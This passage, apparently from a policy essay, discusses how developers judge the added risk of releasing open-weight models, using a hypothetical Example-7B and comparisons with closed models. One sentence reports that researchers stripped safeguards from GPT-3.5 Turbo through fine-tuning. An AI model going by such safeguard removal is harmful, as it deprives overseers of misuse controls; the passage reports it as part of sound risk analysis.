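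Small additions also accumulate. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the best open model's score on dangerous questions by no more than 2 points. Ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise it by 20 points. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Comparing each release with the best open model on a fixed date would show the trend in every release note.

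The result depends heavily on which models the developer chooses for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so a developer that compares its new open model with the closed frontier will usually find no added capability. But a company can monitor a closed model for misuse and cut users off, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models aren't such a safe alternative, because researchers have removed safeguards from the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. That weakens the contrast, but OpenAI can still inspect the training data customers upload or shut the service down.

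The delay before open models catch up with closed ones is valuable. The UK AI Security Institute describes the gap in cyber abilities as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. An open model can shorten that time even if it only matches last winter's closed models.

The comparison should also include models that the same people could run. Tse and colleagues point out that a dangerous ability in a model that needs a rack of GPUs is available mainly to well-funded groups. If Example-7B had the same ability and could run on a laptop, its release would add risk even though the larger model already had that ability.

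A developer can reasonably base a release decision on added risk if it names the models it compared and also reports the absolute result, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. For Example-7B, the release note would need to add the modified copy's score on dangerous tasks and the score of the best model of similar size that people can already download.
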